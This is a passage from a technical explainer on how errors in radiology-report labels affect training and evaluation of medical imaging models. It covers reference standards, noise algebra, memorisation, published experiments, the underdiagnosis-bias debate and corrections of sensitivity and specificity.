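where π is the prevalence in that group and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the two sources. There are six unknowns, because each source has a sensitivity and a specificity and each group has a prevalence. Each group also supplies three independent counts, which makes six. Assuming that both sources do better than chance, only one set of values fits. The label has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the laboratory test has 70% and 95%, and prevalence is 50% in intensive care and 10% among outpatients.

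This works only if the two sources make unrelated errors among patients with the same true state. In the counts above, both sources miss the same 6% of patients with pneumonia. Suppose this overlap were really 15%, because both miss early infections, while each source's sensitivity stayed the same. The model would then estimate sensitivities of 94% and 83% and prevalences of 42% and 8%. It would fit the new counts perfectly, so the developer could not detect the error from its output.

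The model also assumes that each source is equally accurate in both groups. That is doubtful here, because intensive care patients tend to have more severe pneumonia, which is easier to detect, but poorer images, which make detection harder. With more sources, a developer can model some shared errors but still has to guess which sources share them.

### Combining sources by a fixed rule

A composite reference standard replaces the statistical model with a rule, such as "positive if any source is positive". Suppose three sources each have 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, their errors are unrelated, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease.

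| Positive if | Diseased patients found | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any source is positive | 97 | 128 | 43% |
| At least two are positive | 78 | 7 | 92% |
| All three are positive | 34 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 100% |

Counting a patient as positive if any source is positive assumes that the sources almost never give false positives, while requiring all sources to be positive assumes that they almost never miss the disease. Either rule should leave out the label under test, or the label will partly be checked against itself. Every patient should have a result from every source, because under the "any" rule a patient without a CT scan, for example, has one fewer chance to be positive.

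*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* used a looser approach, in which one radiologist read each child's radiograph together with any available laboratory results, CT scans and history. An expert can judge unusual cases better than a rule can, but nobody else can reproduce those judgments exactly. The labels are also not independent of the radiograph's appearance, because the radiograph was part of the evidence.

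### Re-testing only the disagreements

Some studies use a third, better test only on patients for whom the labels and a second source disagree. This method, called discrepant resolution, reduces testing but makes the labels look more accurate than they are, because it counts the labels as correct whenever both sources make the same error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, that the labels and the second source each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, that their errors are independent, and that the third test is perfect. The labels would then appear to have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 91%.

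| | Unrelated misses | Mostly shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients positive on both | 64 | 78 |
| Diseased patients positive on one, so re-tested | 32 | 4 |
| Diseased patients negative on both | 4 | 18 |
| Apparent sensitivity of the labels | 85% | 98% |

Both columns also include nine healthy patients that both sources called positive. Nobody re-tests these patients, so they count as diseased patients that the labels correctly identified. In the right-hand column, 18 diseased patients also count as healthy, and the apparent sensitivity is 18 points too high even though the third test was always correct.

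The estimate is correct only if the two sources are always right when they agree. The re-tests are still useful because they correct errors in the labels. To estimate accuracy, the developer should also re-test a random sample of the patients on whom the sources agree. In the right-hand column, 747 patients are negative on both. Re-testing 250 of them would find about six with the disease, enough to show that the sources are sometimes both wrong.

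### Choosing a source for a target condition

Fytas and colleagues conclude that developers should justify their choice of reference for each finding and each clinical use. The table gives some starting points.

| Target condition | Source to check against | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion or pneumothorax visible on a radiograph | CT, then a second look at the radiograph | Within two days | Hindsight; only some patients have CT |
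| Enlarged heart | CT or heart ultrasound | Within weeks, if the patient is stable | Each method has its own threshold |
| Pneumonia as a disease | Laboratory tests, CT and recovery, judged without the radiograph | During the same illness | Some cases stay uncertain |
| Fracture | CT, or a later radiograph that shows healing | Same day, or after about two weeks | Patients who feel better do not come back |
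| Cancer in a lung nodule | Tissue, or a registry and later CT | Often two years or more | Slow tumours; new tumours elsewhere in the lung |
| Breast cancer missed at screening | Registry linkage and a look back at the mammogram | Until the next screening round | The tumour may have been invisible or absent |

Before relying on a second source, the developer should find out what the person who produced it had already seen. A CT reader who had the radiograph report open, or a doctor who copied a diagnosis from it, may only be repeating the label. The developer also needs to know why some patients have the second source and others do not. If only 300 of 10,000 patients had a CT scan, and all 300 had an abnormal radiograph, the scans can show how many positive labels are false. To check the negative labels, the developer would have to find patients with "clear" radiographs who had CT for an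 unrelated reason, such as a scan before heart surgery.

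## Predicting what label errors do to a trained model

A developer who has estimated how often labels are wrong can use simple algebra to make a first prediction of what a model trained on those labels will learn. Suppose 30% of patients with a finding are labeled negative for it, and 2% of patients without it are labeled positive. These rates are close to the 25% and 2% in the invented audit of 400 images.

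### How wrong labels shift a model's probabilities

Take all the images that look much like a given one, and let p be the share of them that truly show the finding. Let a be the share of positives labelled negative and b the share of negatives labelled positive. An image can have a positive label because the finding is present and the label is right, which has probability (1 − a)p, or because the finding is absent and the label is wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). Together:

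probability of a positive label = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

A flexible model trained in the usual way on enough images learns the probability that an image is labelled positive, not the probability p that it shows the finding, because it has only the labels to learn from. If a is the probability that an image with the finding is labelled negative, and b is the probability that an image without it is labelled positive, the model learns (1 − a)p + b(1 − p). In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a more general version of this formula. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the model learns 0.68p + 0.02. An image that certainly shows the finding scores 0.70, and one that certainly does not scores 0.02. To score 0.5, an image needs a true probability of (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.68, or about 0.71.

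The next table applies this to 1,000 invented images.

| Images | True probability | Patients with the finding | Probability the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 3% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 16% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 43% |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 67% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, a model trained on correct labels would flag the last two groups and find 155 of the 207 patients (75%). The model trained on the faulty labels flags only the last group and finds 95 (46%). Its probabilities are also miscalibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the finding is present. For example, 60% of the images it scores at 43% show the finding.

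The four groups are still in the right order, so the AUC does not change. This holds whenever a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is greater than 1, the model ranks the images backwards.

A developer who knows a and b can correct the shift by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.36, the score that an image with a true probability of 0.5 now receives. This works only if the audit was accurate. If the labels miss 50% of positives, a score of 0.36 corresponds to a true probability of 0.71, so the cut-off is still too high. Radiology reports could realistically omit 50% of enlarged hearts, and at that rate, with b = 0.02, even the most obvious case would not score above 0.5.

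Testing against noisy labels also ranks models correctly only if there are enough images. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains this for the simplest case, in which every label has the same chance f of being flipped. A model's error rate against the labels is then f + (1 − 2f) × its true error rate. If f is 10%, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have rates of 14% and 18%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, and detecting it equally reliably takes about 1.6 times as many images as with error-free labels. If f is 40%, the gap is one point and detecting it takes about 25 times as many.

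### When errors depend on the case

The formula uses the same a and b for every image, which is often unrealistic for radiology reports. Suppose a patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of an enlarged heart, but reports on such patients leave out 80% of enlarged hearts because nothing has changed since the day before. An outpatient has a 40% chance, and reports on outpatients leave out only 10%. With b = 0.02 for both, the model learns a probability of 0.18 for the patient in intensive care and 0.37 for the outpatient. It now ranks the outpatient as more likely to have an enlarged heart, which no single cut-off can fix, and more data of the same kind would only bring the model closer to these wrong values.

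Menon and colleagues show that AUC is not generally robust to case-dependent errors. They prove that the ranking of images is preserved under certain conditions, mainly that errors become rarer as the correct label becomes clearer. A tired reader's errors might fit this pattern, but the errors from reports that omit long-standing enlarged hearts do not, because some of those hearts are obviously enlarged.

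Menon and colleagues also found a case in which label errors can make the ranking wrong without changing the yes-or-no decisions. If each image's chance of a wrong label is below one half and does not depend on the true answer, a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the images correctly. For example, an image with p = 0.9 and a 40% chance of error scores 0.58, while one with p = 0.7 and a 5% chance scores 0.68. Their order is reversed, but both scores are still above 0.5. Radiology reports do not meet this condition either, since omitted findings are far more common in them than invented ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses medical image diagnosis as its standard example of case-dependent errors.

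### Memorising wrong labels

The algebra treats a model as averaging over many similar images. A large neural network can also memorise, meaning that it reproduces the label of each training image separately, even when the label is wrong. In early experiments, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises, ordinary networks could fit an entire dataset with random labels, but when only some labels were wrong, they tended to learn the general patterns first and the wrong labels later.

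Suppose a radiograph that clearly shows a pneumothorax is labeled negative. Early in training, the network gives it a high score for pneumothorax because it resembles other radiographs that show one. Later, the network may learn to predict the negative label from a detail peculiar to that image, such as the position of a wire. If the same detail appears in a new patient's image, it can lower that patient's score too.

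*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) tracked how a network memorises wrong labels in 89 training runs on handwritten digits with deliberate label errors. The network first gave the true digit for most of the mislabelled images, then later memorised nearly all of the wrong labels. On new images with new random label errors, its predictions contained almost no information about those errors. A high score on the training images may therefore show only that the network has memorised the label errors.

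Some researchers stop training early so that a model does not memorise wrong labels, but this can fail because models do not always learn the right labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learned the wrong labels faster than the right ones when every training step used the whole dataset. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes an experiment on pictures of cats and dogs in which some deeper networks made the fewest errors on new images only after they had memorised every random label. Wrong labels are even harder to handle in medical images. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels and found that the methods performed substantially worse when errors were frequent or came from real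 annotation.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

An early medical experiment gave alarming results. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, collected 15,783 chest radiographs from two Korean hospitals, with labels that a chest radiologist had confirmed against CT. They randomly flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels, trained a network to separate normal from abnormal radiographs, and tested it on images with unaltered labels. They did the same with samples of the same size from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The table shows how far the AUC fell compared with training on unflipped labels. Negative numbers mean it rose.

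| Labels flipped | CT-confirmed labels | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

Jang and colleagues concluded that networks are extremely sensitive to wrong labels, and that the public datasets seemed robust only because they already contained so many. Neither conclusion is safe. Flipping 1% of labels shrinks the differences between learned probabilities by only 2% and leaves the ranking alone, so a fall of 0.08 in AUC is hard to explain by the labels. The loss was also larger at 16% than at 32%, and the ChestX-ray14 model improved by 0.041 when 4% of its labels were flipped. Differences between training runs could easily produce such numbers. The team trained each network from scratch for only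 20 passes through the data, which they acknowledged was sometimes too few, and called for repeated runs. (Their P values are puzzling too. For CheXpert, a fall of 0.048 has a P value of 0.86 and a fall of 0.028 has one below 0.001.)

The explanation for the public datasets also fits poorly with the algebra, because random flips shrink the signal left in the labels by the same factor, 1 − 2f, whether the labels started out clean or faulty. The test labels in those datasets also had errors, which would tend to hide part of any loss in performance.

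Jang and colleagues also had doctors re-read samples of the public images and label each one "no finding" or "abnormal". Three physicians who were not radiologists each read 100 images per dataset and agreed with 65% to 84% of the ChestX-ray14 labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels. A radiologist read 200 images per dataset twice and agreed with 67.5% of the ChestX-ray14 labels the first time and 65% the second, and with 81% and then 77% of the CheXpert labels. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a report labeller limited to 14 findings can label a radiograph "no finding" when it shows something not on the list.

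According to the paper, the radiologist's two CheXpert readings agreed on only 112 of the 200 images, but this cannot be right if both readings covered the same images. Each image had only two possible answers, and the radiologist matched the labels on 162 images in the first reading and 154 in the second, so the two readings must have agreed on at least 116.

A better-controlled study found much more tolerance. Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels*, used 10,604 digitised microscope slides for training: 1,499 for coeliac disease, 2,550 for lung cancer and 6,555 for colon cancer. Experts had labelled them from the pathology reports. The team changed between 1% and 50% of the labels at random and trained three types of network ten times at each level. The best type, a vision transformer, reached these F1 scores:

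| Labels changed | Coeliac disease | Lung cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.763 | 0.831 |
| 10% | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.829 |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.643 | 0.807 |

Performance hardly changed with up to 10% wrong labels, and for lung and colon cancer it held up to 20%. The drop for coeliac disease at 20% is less surprising given that only 284 of the 1,499 slides showed the disease. Flipping a fifth of all labels would leave about 227 correct positive labels and add about 243 false ones, so more than half of the slides labelled "coeliac disease" would be normal. The network still scored 0.879. At 50%, yes-or-no labels carry no information (a + b = 1), and the score collapsed. The lung and colon labels had more than two possible answers, so they kept some information. Those datasets were also larger, and the study cannot separate the two possible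 reasons why performance held up better on them.

Marini and colleagues then trained the networks on labels from a real report labeller, which they estimated to be wrong in 2% to 5% of cases. No overall score differed significantly from those of networks trained on expert labels, and the team concluded that the number of errors matters more than their type. But an experiment with so few errors is a weak test of whether the type of error matters. At one hospital, experts found coeliac disease in 61 training slides and the labeller in only 47, so it missed at least 14. All three networks scored slightly lower on that hospital's test slides when trained on the labeller's output. The differences were not significant, but the test included only ten coeliac slides from that hospital.

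Tolerance also depends on what happens to the model after training. In *Good Enough?*, Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation, in which the label is an outline of an organ. They replaced the outlines in four collections of abdominal CT scans with ones drawn by seven AI models. They compared the new outlines with the originals using the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (a perfect match). Average scores ranged from 39 to 95.

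When a network was used directly after training, better outlines gave better results, but the gains were smaller once the outlines were good. Performance levelled off early in the largest collection (5,200 scans), which suggests that quantity partly made up for quality. But when Jaus and colleagues used the faulty outlines only for pre-training and then trained the network further on good ones, they found no evidence that the quality of the pre-training outlines mattered. Pre-training on even the worst outlines gave better results than no pre-training.

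This is useful for deciding where to spend experts' time, but it may not apply to missing diagnoses. The model that drew the worst outlines had received a box around each organ, based on the original outline, so its errors were mostly in where it placed the organ's edge. When a report omits an enlarged heart, the network receives no similar indication that there is anything to find.

### Whether better report labels give better image models

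In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same image model on CheXpert labels from three report labellers and tested each version against the test set's image-derived labels. The version trained on VisualCheXbert's labels reached a prevalence-weighted average AUC of 0.87, and the better of the other two reached 0.83.

Nearly all the improvement came from two of the eight labels. When VisualCheXbert labels replaced those from the CheXpert rules, with uncertain mentions counted as negative, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.84 for atelectasis and from 0.69 to 0.85 for enlarged cardiomediastinum. The average for the other six stayed at about 0.88 to 0.89. VisualCheXbert had learned from an image model's predictions, so some of the gain may have come from that model rather than from a better reading of the reports.

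In the same experiment, when Jain and colleagues counted uncertain mentions as positive, the model trained on labels from the CheXpert rules had an AUC of 0.30 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, meaning it scored a positive image below a negative one about 70% of the time. One possible reason is that reports that name cardiomegaly often do not mention the broader finding. Images with the largest hearts would then be labelled negative, while images with uncertain reports were labelled positive.

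In *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues, 2023), the gain from better labels looks even larger. An image model for pneumothorax reached an AUC of 0.858 when trained on rule-based labels, 0.939 on labels from a trained text model and 0.934 on radiologists' labels. But both sets of automatic labels were almost perfect, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1% for the rules, and 97.2% and 99.5% for the text model. If those rates held for the 4,507 training images, the rule-based labels contained about 33 errors and the text model's labels about 48.

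A gap of 0.08 is unlikely to come from so few errors, especially since the set with fewer errors gave the worse model. Chance differences in training are a more likely cause, unless the rules' few errors were unusually harmful. The finding that the text model's labels worked as well as the radiologists' own is more convincing. Kreutzer and colleagues, whose GPT-4o labels were 98% to 99% correct, did not train a comparison model on human labels, so their study could not measure how much the remaining errors harmed the model.

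### Why omissions do more harm than random flips

Most of these experiments flipped labels at random, so it would be risky to treat Marini and colleagues' 10% as a safe limit for labels taken from radiology reports. If the same fraction f of positives and negatives is flipped, an image with a true probability of 0.5 still scores (1 − 2f) × 0.5 + f = 0.5, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 remains correct. Omitted findings only lower scores, which makes that cut-off too strict.

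When the finding is rare, the overall error rate can be low despite this shift. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the finding. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, 30 positives and 18 negatives are mislabelled, or 4.8% of the dataset. That is less than half of the 10% that the pathology models tolerated, yet a cut-off of 0.5 now corresponds to a true probability of 0.71. Random flips average out in a larger dataset, but omissions still bias the model.

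Omissions also tend to affect a particular type of patient or image, which a network may be able to recognise. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested this on 192,090 mammogram images, which a network had to classify as showing dense or non-dense breasts. In one group of images at a time, they changed the label from dense to non-dense for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. Each group was either the images from one manufacturer's machines, which a network could distinguish perfectly from other manufacturers' images, or a random third of the images, which it could not distinguish from the rest. They set the cut-off to give a 10% false-positive rate on a separate validation set, once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same omissions. The table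 shows sensitivity in the affected group, measured against correct labels.

| Group with omissions | Share of images | No omissions | Omissions in training only | Omissions in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the omissions were a random third, the network could not connect them to any visible feature. They lowered everyone's scores slightly, and a cut-off based on correct labels compensated for this. When the omissions were in Fujifilm images, the network could learn to require stronger signs of density in those images before labelling them positive. The wrong labels made up only about 0.4% of the dataset, but sensitivity for women imaged on Fujifilm machines fell by 17 points. The overall cut-off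 did not compensate for this drop because it was based almost entirely on Hologic images.

In the Hologic data, the omissions affected most of the images and nobody corrected the validation labels. As a result, about 21% of the images labelled non-dense were actually dense. If the model correctly flagged half of those, they would be counted as false alarms and reach the 10% limit on their own. The cut-off therefore had to rise until the model missed nearly half of the dense breasts. With correct validation labels, the same training errors reduced the share of dense breasts detected by less than two percentage points.

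Stanley and colleagues assumed the original density labels were correct and tested only one omission rate. Their results still suggest that a developer with a limited budget should first have experts check the validation images, and then check whether errors are concentrated in any recognisable group.

### The underdiagnosis debate

If reports miss disease more often in some groups of patients, a model trained on them could learn to do the same. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for such differences in models trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined (707,626 images). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients labelled ill for whom the model predicted "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black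 and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random label errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively calling these patients healthy. The pattern differed in ChestX-ray14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease, although the result for the over-80s was based on very few images. They also warned that the labels might already contain doctors' biases, and that nobody had tested the report labellers separately for each group.

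The following year, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not identify the cause. One alternative explanation is a difference in prevalence. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model that learns this will give younger women higher "no finding" scores. With one cut-off for everyone, it will then miss more of the younger women who are ill and raise fewer false alarms among those who are healthy, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) also called for taking other differences between groups into account in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

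Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the test labels, which came from the same reports as the training labels. As an invented example, suppose that two groups each have 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones. The labels are correct in group A, but 30 of the ill patients in group B are labelled healthy. A fair model misses 10% of ill patients in both groups, while an unfair one also misses all 30 mislabelled patients in group B. Both models raise false alarms in 5% of healthy patients.

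| | Group A, either model | Group B, fair model | Group B, unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Patients labelled ill but missed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Patients labelled healthy but flagged | 5.0% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

The unfair model appears to treat the two groups almost identically when judged by the labels, while the fair one appears to raise too many false alarms in group B. The measured underdiagnosis rate is 10% throughout, so it does not reveal the omissions. The quality of the "no finding" label adds to the doubt, since Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.76 for it, and Jain and colleagues found a score of 0.39 at best when they compared the CheXpert rules with labels from the images.

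The objection does not show that the models are fair, and Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that it does. An ill woman whom the model classifies as healthy may go untreated whatever the cause of the error. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Developers can correct for differences in prevalence by adjusting the training or the cut-offs, but they probably need to replace labels that miss more disease in one group.

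Later studies have found similar gaps without settling the cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model that learns from images and text together had underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Again, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Rafferty and Rajan used an error rate that does not depend directly on prevalence and still found worse results in under-represented age and sex groups. This is some evidence that prevalence does not fully explain the gaps, though both studies used public datasets whose labels come from reports.

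*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) argues that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps between patient groups in CheXpert, because radiologists disagreed about equally often in most groups, with larger differences only between age groups. This is weak evidence, because radiologists who look at the same image can agree that a heart is enlarged even if the original report, which supplied the training label, never mentions it. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether reports omit more findings for some patients than for others.

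The mammogram experiment shows that such omissions could cause a gap, at least in a group that a network can recognise. Stanley and colleagues cite evidence that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs almost perfectly. To find out whether reports actually miss more disease in Black patients or women, experts could re-read images from each group without seeing the reports. If 3% of negative labels were wrong in one group and 6% in another, re-reading 200 negatives from each would probably not reveal the difference, and a reliable comparison would take about 750 per group.

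## Correcting test scores for errors in the labels

Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's scores, however well it was trained. The model's apparent sensitivity and specificity are measured against the labels as they are, and its true sensitivity and specificity are what it would score if every label were correct. If the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, a developer can calculate the difference and correct for it.

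### How label errors change a score

Apparent sensitivity is the share of images with a positive label that the model flags. Some of these images really show the finding, and the model flags them at its true sensitivity (Se). The rest have false positive labels, and the model flags them only as often as it flags any image without the finding, which is 1 minus its true specificity (Sp). If PPV is the positive predictive value of the labels, then

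apparent sensitivity = PPV × Se + (1 − PPV) × (1 − Sp)

The same reasoning applies to negative labels. If NPV is the share of negative labels that are correct, then

apparent specificity = NPV × Sp + (1 − NPV) × (1 − Se)

Both shares depend on the prevalence π and on the labels' own sensitivity and specificity, Se_L and Sp_L:

PPV = π × Se_L / (π × Se_L + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_L))

NPV = (1 − π) × Sp_L / ((1 − π) × Sp_L + π × (1 − Se_L))

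Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the labels have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Then 45 of the 900 healthy patients are labeled positive. A perfect model flags only 100 of the 145 patients labeled positive, so its sensitivity appears to be 69%. If the labels' specificity is 90%, there are 90 false positives and the perfect model's apparent sensitivity is 100 / 190, or 53%. The next table gives the perfect model's apparent sensitivity at other prevalences.

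| Prevalence | Label specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

Omitted findings can do great harm in training, but they hardly affect the test scores of a good model when the disease is rare. If the labels missed 25 of the 100 patients and had no false positives, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would still be 100% and its apparent specificity 97%. Omissions affect the scores much more when the condition is very common. At 90% prevalence, labels that miss 5% of patients lower a perfect model's apparent specificity to 69%.

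An audit shows directly what a perfect model would score. In the invented audit of 400 images, readers confirmed 80% of the positive labels and 97% of the negative ones, so a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of 80% and an apparent specificity of 97%. A model whose mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes can exceed both figures only by chance, so a model that exceeds both has probably learned some of the label errors.

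In a more typical example, the model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and prevalence is 10%.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive, flagged by model | 810 | 45 | 855 |
| Labelled positive, not flagged | 90 | 405 | 495 |
| Labelled negative, flagged by model | 90 | 855 | 945 |
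| Labelled negative, not flagged | 10 | 7,695 | 7,705 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the last column. The apparent sensitivity is 855 / 1,350, or 63%, and the apparent specificity is 7,705 / 8,650, or 89%.

With the same model and the same label error rates, the apparent sensitivity would be 81% at a hospital where 30% of patients have the finding, but 31% at one where 2% have it. A model that seems to do badly at a new hospital may therefore be performing as well as before.

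AUC has this problem too, although true AUC does not depend on prevalence. With unrelated errors,

apparent AUC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With the labels in the example, a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.79 at 10% prevalence and 0.88 at 50%. *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis in the Presence of Imperfect* (2025) uses the same two measures of label quality, PPV and NPV, and assumes that labels and scores are unrelated among patients with the same true disease status.

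### When the model and the labels share mistakes

Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and that the labels miss 20 of them, perhaps because the tumours are small and faint. If the model misses the same 20 and finds the other 80, its apparent sensitivity is 80/80, or 100%, but its true sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%.

A model's raw score is not a safe lower bound on its true performance, because errors in the labels can push the score in either direction. Label errors unrelated to the model's own errors make a good model look worse than it is, while errors the model shares with the labels make it look better.

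A model is likely to share the test labels' errors when its training labels come from the same source. For example, test labels from the keyword program behind ChestX-ray14 would count a model as correct when it calls air under the skin emphysema. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers made the boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental radiographs consistently too large or too small. It concludes that testing on noisy labels may hide the effects of noisy training labels.

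Models and labels can also share mistakes without sharing a source, because some images are hard for everyone.

### Solving for the true scores

If errors are unrelated and the developer knows the labels' error rates, the calculation can run backwards. It starts with the true prevalence, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (share labelled positive + Sp_L − 1) / (Se_L + Sp_L − 1)

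In the example, 13.5% of images have a positive label. The estimated true prevalence is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%, or 1,000 of the 10,000 patients.

The developer can then apply the formula to the 1,800 images that the model flagged, of which 855 (47.5%) have a positive label. The result is (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 50%, so 900 of the flagged images really show the finding. The model's sensitivity is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. The other 900 are false alarms among 9,000 patients without the finding, which gives a specificity of 90%, and both figures match the true values.

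Combining the two steps gives a single formula for sensitivity:

true sensitivity = (flagged and labelled positive − (1 − Sp_L) × flagged) / (labelled positive − (1 − Sp_L) × all images)

A developer needs to know only the labels' specificity to correct a model's sensitivity, because the labels' sensitivity cancels out of the calculation. Correcting the model's specificity requires only the labels' sensitivity.

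Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, attribute this correction to Staquet and colleagues and show that it is equivalent to an earlier one by Gart and Buck. They apply it to 261 people with HIV who had a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus. The reference standard was a biopsy, which an earlier study had found to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The cell test was positive in 40 of the 62 people with a positive biopsy, an apparent sensitivity of 65%. The corrected figure is 89%, and specificity rises from 89% to 96%. (The paper gives the estimated prevalence as 0.27, but its own formula gives 0.23.)

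Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tested a rival method by Brenner, which lowered the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 50%. According to *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications Resulting from Use*, they may have misread Brenner's equations, which calculate apparent scores from true ones. Applying these equations to scores that are already apparent would add the effect of the label errors a second time. Developers can easily make the same mistake, because the equations for the two directions look alike.

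### How the correction can fail

The correction is very sensitive to the labels' specificity when the finding is uncommon. The next table uses the same 10,000 images but changes the specificity that the developer believes the labels have.

| Assumed label specificity | Estimated prevalence | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12.1% | 76% |
| 96% | 11.0% | 82% |
| 95% (correct) | 10.0% | 90% |
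| 94% | 8.9% | Almost 100% |
| 93% | 7.8% | 112% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed label specificity changes the corrected sensitivity by eight to ten points, and an error of two can produce an impossible value. An audit of 200 positive labels would still leave the corrected sensitivity uncertain. If readers overturned 67 of them, the 95% interval for the proportion overturned would correspond to a label specificity of about 94% to 96%, and so to a corrected sensitivity of about 83% to 99%.

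Published intervals can leave out this uncertainty. The 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity of the cell test is 79% to 95%, but it was calculated as if 89% were an ordinary proportion of 62 people and the biopsy's error rates were known exactly. If the biopsy's specificity were 88% instead of 91%, the corrected sensitivity would be 106%.

These jumps come from the denominator, which is the number of positive labels minus the expected number of false positives. When prevalence is low, those two numbers are close, so the denominator is small. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions at prevalences of 1% and 2%. They warn that the method can give impossible results at prevalences below 10% or above 90%, and most findings in a typical chest radiograph dataset fall in that range.

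A developer should not correct test scores using a report labeller's published accuracy, which ignores findings missing from the reports, or using error rates from another setting without checking them. If reports omit findings more often for some groups of patients, the developer needs to measure error rates in each group and use them to correct that group's scores.

Shared errors are harder to detect. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated a modest amount of sharing between a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity and a reference standard with 90% for both. The two were both positive in 77% of patients with the disease, when unrelated errors would have given 72%, and in 7% of healthy patients instead of 2%. At a prevalence of 30%, the formulas then give these results:

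| | True | Apparent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 82% | 101% |
| Specificity | 80% | 85% | 89% |

Here the correction does more harm than good, because the apparent scores were already slightly too high and it raises them further.

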